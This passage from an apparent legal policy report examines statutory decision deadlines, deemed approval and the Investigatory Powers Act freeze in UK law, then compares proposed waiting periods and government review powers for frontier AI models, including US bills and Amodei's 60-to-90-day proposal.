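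Under the decision, if the rules list what an application must contain, the clock starts when the council has those items, even if officials want more. The Murrells could therefore count from the day their papers arrived. Buyers of financial firms have weaker protection, because their clock starts only when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) acknowledges the notice. A buyer who thinks the FCA is wrong to treat a notice as incomplete would have to persuade a court to order the FCA to acknowledge it.

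In *Gluck v Secretary of State for Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2020), Gluck argued that an applicant and a council could not agree to extend the 56-day period for prior approval, and that he had therefore gained permission when it ran out. The rules allow "such longer period as may be agreed" in writing, but he claimed that this did not apply where the rules also set a specific period. The High Court rejected the argument (judgment published by Francis Taylor Building, a barristers' chambers), and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision later that year.

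Without that ruling, a council with one unanswered question on day 55 would have had to refuse the application or lose control of the development. The ruling also means that a developer can lose a deemed approval by agreeing to an extension. An applicant who signs a routine request for two more weeks might not realise that this postpones the date of deemed approval.

Councils often grant permission subject to conditions, for example that the builder must get approval for the drainage plans before starting work. The council normally has eight weeks to approve such details. Since 2015, applicants in England have been able to obtain a *deemed discharge*, which treats the details as approved if the council has not decided by a date the applicant names. The applicant must give the council notice of that date, usually no earlier than six weeks after the council received the application. The date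 cannot fall within the original eight weeks or within 14 days of the notice.

The warning makes this a safer form of deemed approval than the 56-day rule, because a council that has lost an application gets two weeks to find it. This form of approval also excludes several sensitive kinds of condition, including many that deal with flood risk, contaminated land or archaeology. For those, the applicant can appeal under section 78 instead.

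Whether silence counts as approval depends mostly on how much a public authority has already decided. National rules already allow the type of development before anyone applies for prior approval, and the council has already accepted the building before anyone asks to discharge a condition. An ordinary application may still raise the question of whether there should be a building at all, and approval by default could leave neighbours with a permanent mistake.

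### When the law states a deadline but no consequence

Courts used to divide legal requirements into *mandatory* ones, where an official's breach made the decision invalid, and *directory* ones, where it did not. The labels were little help in a new case, because a judge generally had to decide what the consequence of a breach should be before choosing a label.

The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Hong Kong, moved away from them in *Wang v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (1994). Wang had objected to his tax assessments, and the law required the tax authority to decide his objection within a reasonable time. He argued that it had taken far too long and had therefore lost the power to decide, which would have freed him from the assessments.

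The Privy Council asked whether the legislature intended the official to comply with the time limit and, if so, whether it also intended that an official who missed it would lose the power to decide, making any late decision void. It answered yes to the first question and no to the second. Wang could have asked a court during the delay to order a decision, but he could not use the delay to escape the tax.

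In *R v Soneji* (2005), the House of Lords, then the highest court for most British cases, considered a deadline that applied to a judge. Soneji and another man had pleaded guilty to offences involving the proceeds of crime. The judge could postpone a decision on confiscating their profits for up to six months after conviction, or longer in exceptional circumstances. The judge made confiscation orders after more than six months, without properly establishing that the circumstances were exceptional, and the Court of Appeal quashed them.

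The House of Lords restored the orders. Lord Steyn thought the courts should focus on the consequences of a breach and ask whether Parliament could fairly be taken to have intended total invalidity. The delay had done the two men little harm. Letting them keep the proceeds because of a procedural error would have defeated the purpose of the law.

A breach can still invalidate the proceedings. Three years later, in *R v Clarke*, the House of Lords quashed convictions because the trial had begun without a signed indictment, the formal document setting out the charges. The judges thought Parliament had meant that no valid trial could take place without the signature, even though its absence seems a smaller matter than six months' delay.

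The most recent leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *A1 Properties (Sunderland) Ltd v Tudor Studios RTM Company Ltd* (2024), a dispute between private parties over a missed notice. Leaseholders can form a company to take over the management of their block of flats, but the company must serve a claim notice on every landlord. The company at Tudor Studios failed to serve one on A1 Properties, an intermediate landlord. According to the judgment, two tribunals had already held that this failure did not defeat the claim, the first because A1 Properties had no management responsibilities.

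Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court hands down significant judgment on statutory interpretation* (2024) notes that the same question arises in every area of law when a statute sets out a procedure without specifying what happens if someone departs from it. The Supreme Court considered the purpose of the requirement within the whole scheme, and whether upholding the process despite the breach would cause prejudice or injustice in the particular case. It dismissed the appeal by the landlord, A1 Properties, which had taken part in the tribunal proceedings and, as LexisNexis' *UKSC confirms failure to serve RTM claim notice on intermediate landlord* (2024) explains, had raised nothing that would have defeated the claim.

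Tanfield Chambers' *Supreme Court judgment in A1 Properties (Sunderland) v Tudor Studios RTM Co* (2024) presents the case as resetting how courts treat minor procedural errors in property law, and notes that it partly overruled stricter guidance from 2015. LexisNexis emphasises that the result depended heavily on the facts and contrasts the scheme with more prescriptive property legislation. The two views are compatible, but the second gives a regulator reason to doubt that a court would forgive its delay.

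### Applying the test to a late decision

A court would first check whether the Act states what happens when a deadline is missed. Planning law does so for ordinary applications and for prior approval. If an Act gives a power only for a limited period, a late decision is invalid because the power has ended. If the Act does not specify the consequence, as with a call-in after the first 30 working days under the National Security and Investment Act, the court has to consider the purpose of the deadline and who each result would harm.

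Suppose an Act bars a firm from selling a product without approval and gives the regulator 30 working days to decide, but does not specify the consequence of a late decision. The regulator refuses on day 37. The firm asks a court to treat the refusal as void.

A firm that challenged a refusal because it came seven days late would probably lose. Even if it won, it would have no approval, and the court could tell the regulator to decide again, after which the regulator could refuse again. The deadline protects the firm from waiting too long, and a seven-day delay would rarely justify putting a dangerous product on sale. The firm would have a better case if the regulator had used the extra week to gather evidence that the firm never had a chance to answer, although that argument would be about fairness as much as time.

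The result is less certain if the bar on sales ends on day 30. The firm might launch on day 31, sign up customers, and receive a prohibition on day 37. The deadline is meant to let the firm know when it can safely start, and a late prohibition would defeat that purpose. The firm would also have suffered harm by relying on the date. But a court might still uphold the prohibition if the product threatened lives, since the court in *Soneji* gave weight to the public interest as well as to the person affected by the delay.

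If the regulator approved the product on day 37, a rival could not easily overturn the approval by pointing to the missed deadline, because the time limit exists mainly for the applicant's benefit.

These are predictions, because no judge has applied the test to a hold on an AI model. Neither a firm planning a launch nor a regulator planning its work could rely on them. Parliament could remove most of the uncertainty with one sentence in the Act.

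### Asking a court to end a delay

A firm still waiting for a decision can apply for *judicial review*, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. If the regulator has broken a duty to decide, the judge can make a *mandatory order* requiring a decision by a set date, or declare that the delay is unlawful. The judge will not normally grant the approval, and the regulator can obey the order by refusing it. The firm usually gets no compensation for delay alone.

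A fixed deadline makes a claim over delay much easier to prove. If the law requires only a decision within a reasonable time, the firm has to show that the delay has become unreasonable, and judges are reluctant to move one applicant ahead of others in the queue. In *R (FH) v Home Secretary* (2007), which involved people who had waited years for immigration decisions, the High Court warned that claims based on delay alone would succeed only in very exceptional cases. The medicines regulator's current duty to take "all reasonable steps" to decide a clinical trial application in time is stricter than a reasonable-time requirement but weaker than a fixed deadline.

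A shortage of staff does not release a public body from a fixed legal duty. In *R (Imam) v Croydon London Borough Council* (2023), a council had failed in its duty to find suitable housing for a disabled woman and argued that its resources were limited. The Supreme Court held that a lack of money did not remove the duty. Limited resources could affect whether the court made a mandatory order and how long it gave the council to comply, but the council had to explain in detail why it could not comply. A regulator with a backlog would probably have to give the same kind of explanation.

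Under the ordinary procedure, a firm should first write to the regulator, normally allowing 14 days for a reply. After the firm starts its claim and serves the papers, the regulator has up to 21 days to respond. Five weeks can therefore pass before a judge considers whether the case should go ahead, and a full hearing may be months away. In an urgent case, the firm can ask the court to shorten these steps, and a judge can look at the papers within days or even hours.

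The first letter is sometimes enough, because a regulator that is plainly out of time has little to gain from a court case. It may decide the application, which ends the dispute about delay. A firm with a right of appeal will usually have to use it instead of seeking judicial review, which courts treat as a last resort. One practical benefit of deemed refusal is that it gives an applicant an appeal on the merits without having to prove that the delay was unlawful.

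A judge could also make a temporary order while the case continues. An order letting the firm sell the product would be very hard to get, because the court would have to weigh the firm's losses against a risk the regulator had not finished assessing.

### A general rule of deemed approval for services

*The Provision of Services Regulations 2009* contain the nearest thing in British law to a general rule of deemed approval. They implemented an EU directive on services and stayed in force after Brexit. They apply to schemes that require a business to notify a public authority, or get its permission, to provide a service.

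Regulation 19 requires the authority to set a reasonable period for decisions and publish it in advance. The authority can extend the period once, for a limited time, if the complexity of the issue justifies it. It must give the applicant reasons before the original period ends. If the authority misses the deadline, the authorisation "is deemed to have been granted", unless different arrangements are in place.

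Those different arrangements need an overriding reason in the public interest, which can include the legitimate interests of other people. An authority therefore has to justify leaving an applicant without an answer. In most British regimes, a firm that receives no answer has nothing to rely on unless the particular Act provides for deemed approval.

The Regulations exclude many of the services for which silence would be most dangerous or for which other rules exist:

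- financial services, healthcare, transport and private security
- electronic communications, to the extent that certain EU directives covered them, and audiovisual services
- gambling, temporary work agencies and some social services, such as childcare provided by the state
- services connected with official authority, and those of notaries and bailiffs appointed by the government
- the managers of certain gas and electricity industry codes

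The Provision of Services Regulations 2009 do not apply to taxation or affect immigration law. Regulation 19 also excludes schemes governed by pre-November 2009 legislation that implemented EU obligations. Because the Regulations do not cover financial services, the FCA's deemed approval of acquisitions has to rest on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

Ministers amended the Regulations on 15 April 2026, and the changes take effect on 1 October, according to UK Parliament's *Provision of Services (Amendment and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). The draft published in March, *The Provision of Services (Amendment and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026*, leaves deemed approval and its public interest exception unchanged. Applications an authority received before the start date continue under the old rules.

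The amendments do change when the clock starts. The period ran from when the applicant had submitted all the documentation under the 2009 wording, but under the draft it runs from when the application is "complete for the purposes of processing", meaning that the authority has received everything the scheme requires. The authority must check this "without undue delay" and tell the applicant when the period begins and how long it lasts. If anything is missing, the authority must explain what.

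That check has no limit in days, so an authority that wants more time can delay the start of the period, as in several other regimes. An applicant could use the reasoning in *Murrell* to argue that the application was complete once the listed papers had arrived. The draft also exempts the authority from sending a decision notice when an application is approved because the authority missed the deadline. The applicant may then have only the authority's letter confirming the processing period, with no proof of the approval.

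In 2023 the government considered limiting the public interest reasons for not applying deemed approval to five, including public safety or security and consumer protection. It decided against this because regulators might lose some of their ability to regulate. Instead, an authority that does not apply deemed approval will have to publish its reason, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Provision of Service Regulations (PoSRs) Consultation*. One respondent said deemed approval should not apply to its scheme because nobody could lawfully provide the service without being registered. But every hold bans a service until it is approved, and regulation 19 was written for schemes of that kind, so the respondent would need a reason beyond the ban itself.

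The consultation is weak evidence of how often applications are approved because an authority did not respond in time. It drew only nine online responses and five letters, and when the department asked authorities how many incomplete applications they received, most did not answer that part.

A licensing scheme for frontier AI models could unintentionally fall under regulation 19. A company that sells access to a model provides a service for payment, and none of the exclusions clearly covers it. The exemption for older legislation could not apply to a new Act. The draft amendments also remove a restriction that had kept most overseas providers, and so most leading AI developers, outside these rules. If an AI Act set a review period but did not say what happens when the regulator misses the deadline, a developer could argue that its model was approved by default under regulation 19.

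The regulator could answer that public safety justified a different arrangement, but its case would be much stronger if it had published that arrangement before the deadline passed. Parliament could settle the point by stating in the Act that the regulator's silence does not count as approval. Regulation 19 might not help a developer that gives away its model's weights, because the Regulations define a service as an activity normally provided for payment.

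## Surveillance-law notices that freeze a technology company's changes during a review

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs surveillance, contains the closest thing in British law to a hold on a software change. Ministers can order a phone or internet company to keep the ability to hand over customers' data when the police or intelligence agencies have legal authority to demand it. A company that asks for a review of the order must not make changes that would weaken that ability during the review. The review is limited to 180 days, but the law sets no consequence if the minister misses that deadline.

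### The notices and the freeze

These orders are called notices. A *technical capability notice* requires a company to maintain systems that help carry out warrants, and it can require the company to remove encryption it has applied to customers' data. A *data retention notice* requires it to keep records such as who contacted whom and when. A *national security notice* requires other steps that a minister considers necessary for national security. Before giving a notice, the minister, usually the Home Secretary, must consult the company and get approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge who oversees surveillance powers.

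Companies that provide web-based email, messaging apps and cloud services can receive a notice, as can phone networks, according to the Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025). Some notices can go to companies outside Britain.

*The Investigatory Powers (Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2018* give a company 28 days from the date of a notice to refer any requirement it considers unreasonable back to the minister. When a company refers all or part of a technical capability or national security notice, it does not have to comply with the referred parts until the minister has reviewed them, but it must not make any "relevant changes" to the services the notice covers (section 257 of the 2016 Act, in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*).

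A relevant change is one that "would have a negative effect on the capability" of the company to give any help the Act may require. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added this freeze and a matching one for data retention notices. Before then, a company could keep changing its product during a review it had asked for.

In this invented example, a messaging company stores customers' backups in a form it can read. In May 2027, it plans to launch backups that only the customer can unlock. On 8 February the minister gives it a notice requiring it to stay able to supply readable backups, and on 1 March the company refers the notice for review. From that day it cannot launch the new backups. It can still redesign the app or add video calls, as long as these changes do not reduce the help it can give with a warrant.

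The code allows routine security patches during a review. The Act has no such exception, although a patch that only fixes a defect would rarely reduce the company's ability to help.

A company can refer a single requirement for review, perhaps one it thinks too expensive. It is then temporarily excused from that requirement only, but the freeze in section 257 seems, as worded, to cover every service to which the notice applies.

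The minister can enforce the freeze by asking a civil court for an injunction. If a company abroad has received a technical capability notice, the minister can do this only if the notice concerns interception or communications data (records of who contacted whom). Only a company in the United Kingdom can receive a national security notice.

### The 180 days

The 180-day limit comes from *The Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025*, in force since June 2025. It is counted in calendar days, and the day of the referral is the first. The limit is almost 26 weeks, about five weeks longer than the combined fixed periods in a national security review of an investment.

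The minister who gave the notice also decides the review, after consulting the Technical Advisory Board and a Judicial Commissioner. The Board, which has equal numbers of industry and government representatives, considers the technical requirements and the cost to the company. The Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. Both must give the company and the minister a chance to present evidence.

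| Stage | Time limit | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the company and the minister | Any date the Judicial Commissioner sets | Not stated |
| Reports by the Board and the Judicial Commissioner | None of their own | Not applicable |
| Minister's decision to confirm, vary or revoke the notice | 30 days from the later report | The minister alone, in exceptional circumstances, but not beyond the end of the whole review |
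| Approval of a decision to confirm or vary | None stated | Not applicable |
| Whole review | 180 days from the referral | The minister, a Judicial Commissioner and the company, by agreement |

In the example, the review period ends on 27 August 2027. The minister gets the full 30 days only if both reports arrive by 29 July. If they arrive later, the minister still has to finish by 27 August unless the company and a Judicial Commissioner agree to more time.

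The code gives two examples of exceptional circumstances: a new minister taking office, and a terrorist incident or other national security emergency. Even then, the minister needs the company's consent to take the review past 180 days, whereas a minister reviewing an investment can add time without the buyer's consent. An agreed extension has no maximum length, and the parties can agree to more than one.

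The Regulations have no stop-the-clock rule. If one side is slow to produce evidence, the Judicial Commissioner can set it a deadline, and the Board and the Commissioner can disregard any evidence that misses it. Delay can therefore weaken that side's case without lengthening the freeze. This approach would suit other regimes where the firm holds most of the evidence, provided the regulator could safely decide without the missing material.

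A company with a feature ready to launch will want a quick decision, because each week of the review costs it money. A company that has no such plans and simply objects to the notice benefits from a long review, because it does not have to comply in the meantime. It might then readily agree to an extension.

### After day 180

If the minister revokes the notice, the freeze ends and the company can launch its feature. If the minister confirms it, the company must comply, so a temporary ban may become a lasting one. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the Judicial Commissioners, must approve any decision to confirm or vary a notice. The rules set no separate time limit for that approval, and under the code the company does not have to meet the disputed requirements until the Commissioner gives it.

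The law is much less clear if day 180 passes without a decision. Under section 257, both the freeze and the exemption from compliance last until the minister "has reviewed the notice". On a literal reading, both continue, so the minister cannot enforce the disputed requirements and the company cannot launch its feature.

The company could argue that the freeze was meant to end with the review period. It could cite the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2025), a response to a public consultation, which defends the time limit on the ground that companies will know how long they must maintain the status quo. They would not know this if the freeze could outlast the limit. But the literal reading is probably stronger, because section 257 ties the end of the freeze to the review itself, not to a date. A court might also hesitate to let a company remove access for good because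 officials were a week late. The company's safer course would be to ask for an order requiring the minister to decide.

An unresolved review benefits the minister if the notice is meant to preserve existing access, as in the backup example, because the freeze keeps that access in place. If the notice requires a new capability, the company benefits instead, because it does not have to build the capability. The pressure to decide on time is therefore weakest when a company is waiting to launch a security feature.

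A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds requirements to it, and the freeze would presumably lapse with it. This is a weak limit, because the minister can renew the notice with a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and if the company refers the renewed notice for review, a new freeze begins.

### Advance notice of changes

The 2024 Act also created the *notification notice*, which requires a company to tell the minister about planned changes. The minister can give one to a company that has helped with a warrant or similar request, but must first consult the company and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner does not have to approve the notice, and the company cannot refer it for the 180-day review.

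The 2025 Regulations define "relevant change" differently, as a change with a "material effect" on the company's ability to help, such as keeping data for a shorter period, becoming less able to supply the content of messages, or closing a service. They exclude changes by companies with 10,000 or fewer users and patches that fix a defect without altering what the software is meant to do. According to the code, extra encryption is not a patch of that kind and might count as a relevant change.

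The company must notify the minister "a reasonable time before" making the change, but the law does not set a number of days. Under the code, the details are left to discussions with each company, and companies should give more notice of bigger changes. For example, a company that cuts its retention period from six months to seven days should give more notice than one that cuts it to five months. The minister aims to ask for any further information within ten working days, but the company does not have to wait for an answer or get consent.

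The duty still creates a short wait, because a company that told the minister about a major change on Monday and launched it on Tuesday would probably be in breach. If the minister wants to stop the launch, officials must consult the company about a separate notice, obtain a Judicial Commissioner's approval and serve the notice before the launch date. If the feature launches first, the freeze cannot restore access already lost. The government is therefore under time pressure at this stage, whereas in an approval regime the firm has to wait however long the preliminaries take.

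### The objection that a review is a veto

In January 2024, while the proposals were before Parliament, Apple called them an unprecedented overreach and warned that Britain could secretly veto new protections for users worldwide. Computing's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill set to become law following Royal Assent* reported a similar concern, that the law might let the government block new security technologies. The trade association techUK complained in *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* that notification notices would apply to an undefined list of services, private to each company, and that companies could face conflicting duties under foreign law.

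When the Home Office consulted on the detailed rules, several of the 19 respondents feared that notification notices, and the freeze during a review, would prevent companies from innovating or making necessary security updates. ITIF, an American technology think tank, asked in its *Comments to UK Home Office Codes of Practice Investigatory Powers Amendment Act* (2025) for a narrower definition of "negative effect" and an assurance that the government would not unreasonably impede the closure of a service.

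The Home Office replied that a notification notice gives ministers no power to veto a product, that it does not cover security patches, and that the notices regime has operated for decades without a demonstrable effect on innovation. It is correct that ministers get no veto, but this does not answer the objection to the freeze, which does stop a launch. The regime's record is weak evidence because the freeze is new and companies cannot normally reveal that they have received a notice. The Home Office also argued that the freeze only requires companies to maintain the access that existed before the notice, and that this does not prejudge the result of the review.

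The freeze can fairly be called a veto if the minister confirms the notice, or lets the deadline pass and the freeze continues, but the word is too strong if the minister revokes the notice after 180 days. Even a temporary freeze could delay a major feature by a year if the company releases such features only in an annual update.

The government argues that, without the freeze, a company could remove the disputed access during the review, making the notice pointless before the minister decided. When a Commons committee considered the Regulations in June 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said companies should not be able to "unilaterally remove" powers to investigate terrorists by changing their technology. The committee approved the Regulations without discussing the length of the review, according to Hansard's *Draft Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical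 Advisory Board) Regulations 2025*.

### Apple's encrypted cloud storage

The best-known dispute over a notice became public through a leak on 7 February 2025, when the Washington Post reported that the government had ordered Apple the month before to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its strongest encryption for cloud storage, to new users in Britain. In April the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, confirmed that Apple had brought a case. It rejected the government's request to keep the case's existence secret.

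In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the government had given Apple a new notice in September, this time limited to British users' data.

These reports did not establish whether Apple had asked the minister for a review, so they do not show whether a freeze applied or how long it lasted. The first reported notice also came about five months before the 180-day limit took effect. A freeze would not have stopped Apple withdrawing the feature, because removing encryption increases the access a company can give.

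### A hold that follows the company's own request

In an approval regime, the hold applies to every firm that needs approval, and a firm has to file to get out of it. Under section 257, a company triggers the hold by challenging the notice. If it accepts the notice, it avoids the hold but has to comply. A long review therefore makes challenging a notice less attractive, especially for a company with a feature nearly ready. If an AI law copied this design, a developer could release models freely until the regulator gave it an order, and would face a hold only if it disputed the order.

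### Enforcing a deadline in secret

The company must not reveal that a notice exists, or what it contains, without the minister's permission. The government doesn't name the companies either, arguing that criminals might switch to other services. Customers may therefore never learn that a review has delayed a security feature, and outsiders cannot tell how long a review takes.

The rules on surveillance notices do not require the government to publish how long its reviews take, and a company whose review is overdue cannot complain to the press or warn its investors. This secrecy removes much of the pressure to finish on time that published extensions create in merger control and annual figures create in investment reviews.

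The company may need the minister's permission even to consult an outside lawyer. The Act prohibits disclosure to "any other person" without permission, and the code lists legal advisers among the people to whom the minister might allow disclosure. On that wording, a company that wanted to sue over a missed deadline could need permission from the minister who missed it. A refusal would be hard to defend, but asking takes time.

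The company can speak to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office without permission and can complain to the Tribunal. A Judicial Commissioner takes part in every review and must agree to any extension beyond 180 days, so at least one independent person knows the deadline. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner could mention a missed deadline in the annual report to Parliament, although the Prime Minister can remove passages before publication. None of these safeguards lets the Commissioner end the freeze or make the minister's decision.

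## Waiting periods tried or proposed for frontier AI models

Most of the waiting periods that governments and companies have tried or proposed for frontier AI models are American, and few resemble the time limits on a UK regulator's review. Some delay a model's release to customers. Others postpone training a new model. A third kind stops a developer from using a finished model to build its successor, though the developer could still sell the finished model to the public.

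| Measure | What has to wait | Length | What starts it | Who can extend it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export directive, June 2026 | Access by people who are not US citizens | No fixed period reported | A government order | The government | The government lifts it |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release | None reported | Not reported | Not reported | The regulator approves the model |
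| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a new model to build its successor | 60 to 90 days | Probably the end of training | A government agency | The period runs out |
| Anthropic's own rule | The same | 14 days | The end of training | Anthropic | The period runs out |
| Anthropic's training delay | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | The planned start in November | Anthropic | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment |
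| Anthropic's release pause | General release of some new models | Open-ended | Anthropic's decision | Anthropic | Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | OpenAI's decision | OpenAI | OpenAI resumes |

### Review by the US government

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington research institute, describes how the release changed thinking in the White House, which had opposed most AI regulation. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an executive order that would keep models with serious security implications from the public until they had been "proven safe".

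The order that followed in June was much weaker. According to CSIS, it created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. Any review period under it is therefore only a request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements left CAISI in much the same position as Britain's AI Security Institute.

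On 12 June the government instead used a compulsory power, an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, for anyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic then withdrew Fable, which was already widely available, and the version of Mythos it offered to selected users, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

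For users abroad, the effect was close to a release hold. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, found it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to resort to an export law to keep the models from the public for a time. Lieu was speaking in July and seems to have regarded the episode as over, which would mean it lasted less than seven weeks. Export law controls who may have a technology, so a restriction has no fixed deadline and can last as long as officials remain worried.

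By December the voluntary framework had apparently become more like a licence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They made the remark in passing and did not say how long approval takes or whether any company has gone ahead without it. But it is plausible, because the government had shown in June that it could take a model away from foreign customers, and the president's request in September had kept new models from British testers for a time.

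Under an informal approval process, a developer has none of the protections of a review clock. Officials issue no acceptance notice to start the clock, so their decision cannot be late. A court would also have trouble ordering them to finish a review that no law requires.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in the autumn, has given the developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

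### Bills in Congress

Three bills would let the government block a dangerous model. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on whether a developer must wait for permission.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system. Independent verification organisations would test advanced models, and a developer could not release one until the regulator approved it. The regulator could therefore keep a model off the market by doing nothing, as with notifiable deals under Britain's National Security and Investment Act.

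The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before internal use or release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

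Evaluators who already work inside a company could start testing while a model is still in training, which would shorten the wait afterwards. An outside regulator usually starts once it receives the company's documents. But the draft would also cover internal use, so a slow test could keep both the company's engineers and its customers from using the model.

The SAFE AI draft would also let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the resources companies put into building them, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These limits would apply continuously, so there would be no review to set a deadline for.

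Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues criticise the delay as far too long given the pace of AI. The delay could also harm developers, because if the Secretary halted a model in the first year, the testing system that might show it was safe to release would not yet exist, and the halt could last until that system was set up.

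The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, has changed since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described a bill under which developers would publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. Trahan reworked it in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions new audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build other models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill includes the power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a regulator would have more freedom to decide what counts as dangerous, and a developer would find it harder to predict how long a dispute might last.

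Hashim and colleagues mention no decision deadline, stop-the-clock rule or default outcome for any of the three. Their article is a short comparison of the main powers and may leave out procedural rules, so the bills may well contain time limits. A lack of time limits would be most serious under MONITOR, because officials could block a model indefinitely without ever deciding that it was dangerous. If a power requires the Secretary to issue an order, the government at least has to make a decision that someone can challenge.

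A fourth proposal comes from three senators. Its text had not been published in September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on it. The proposal would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court, but this right would do little for a company still waiting for a decision.

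Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers an operator that offers a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A newly launched model would presumably have earned nothing in the previous year, so the bill looks unsuitable for holding one back. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days, but Broadband Breakfast mentions no limit on how long a shutdown could last.

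None of these proposals was law at the start of December. Of the three main bills, only SAFE AI had formal support from both parties in its latest version.

### Amodei's proposal for a legal wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does specify a number of days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a proposal he published on 30 November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. One of his main concerns is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build more capable models. In its full form, a model would build its successor without human involvement.

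Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on any new model that is much more capable than earlier ones. During that time, the developer could use the model for safety work but not to improve the next generation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend the period. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the extension could be substantial. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a model before it was used to make another.

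If a developer finished training such a model on 1 March 2027, and the period ran in calendar days from 2 March, a 60-day wait would last until 30 April and a 90-day wait until 30 May. The developer could sell the model to customers from 2 March, unless some other rule stopped it. The proposal therefore limits internal use, although it could delay later releases by slowing the research that leads to them.

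Sixty calendar days is slightly longer than the 40 working days that the Competition and Markets Authority has for its first review of a merger. Ninety is about a week longer than the 60 working days in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must assess a buyer. Those authorities have to reach a decision within the period, but the waiting period in Amodei's proposal would end by itself unless the agency extended it in time. The developer would not have to file anything or receive an approval.

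This resembles deemed approval, because the agency's silence works in the developer's favour. But it gives the developer less certainty than the FCA's rule, because the agency could apparently extend the wait without the developer's consent, and no report of the essay gives a maximum. If Congress wanted developers to be able to plan their research around the 90 days, a law that copied the proposal would need a longstop.

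It would also need a definition of a much more capable model. A developer might avoid the wait by making several small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. Amodei wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds for a separate rule on training and deployment, and the same agency could perhaps set this threshold too.

For releases, Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed independent testers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, says that the authorities could stop a release, or training and use inside the company, under clear procedures if the risk to society was unacceptable. The published accounts of the essay apply the 60 to 90 days only to the self-improvement rule and do not suggest that a regulator would have to finish testing a model for release in that time.

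The essay's proposals go further than those in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published a few weeks earlier, in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. An Anthropic lobbyist later promised to revise the draft, according to UA.News, so it is unclear which position the company will press on Congress.

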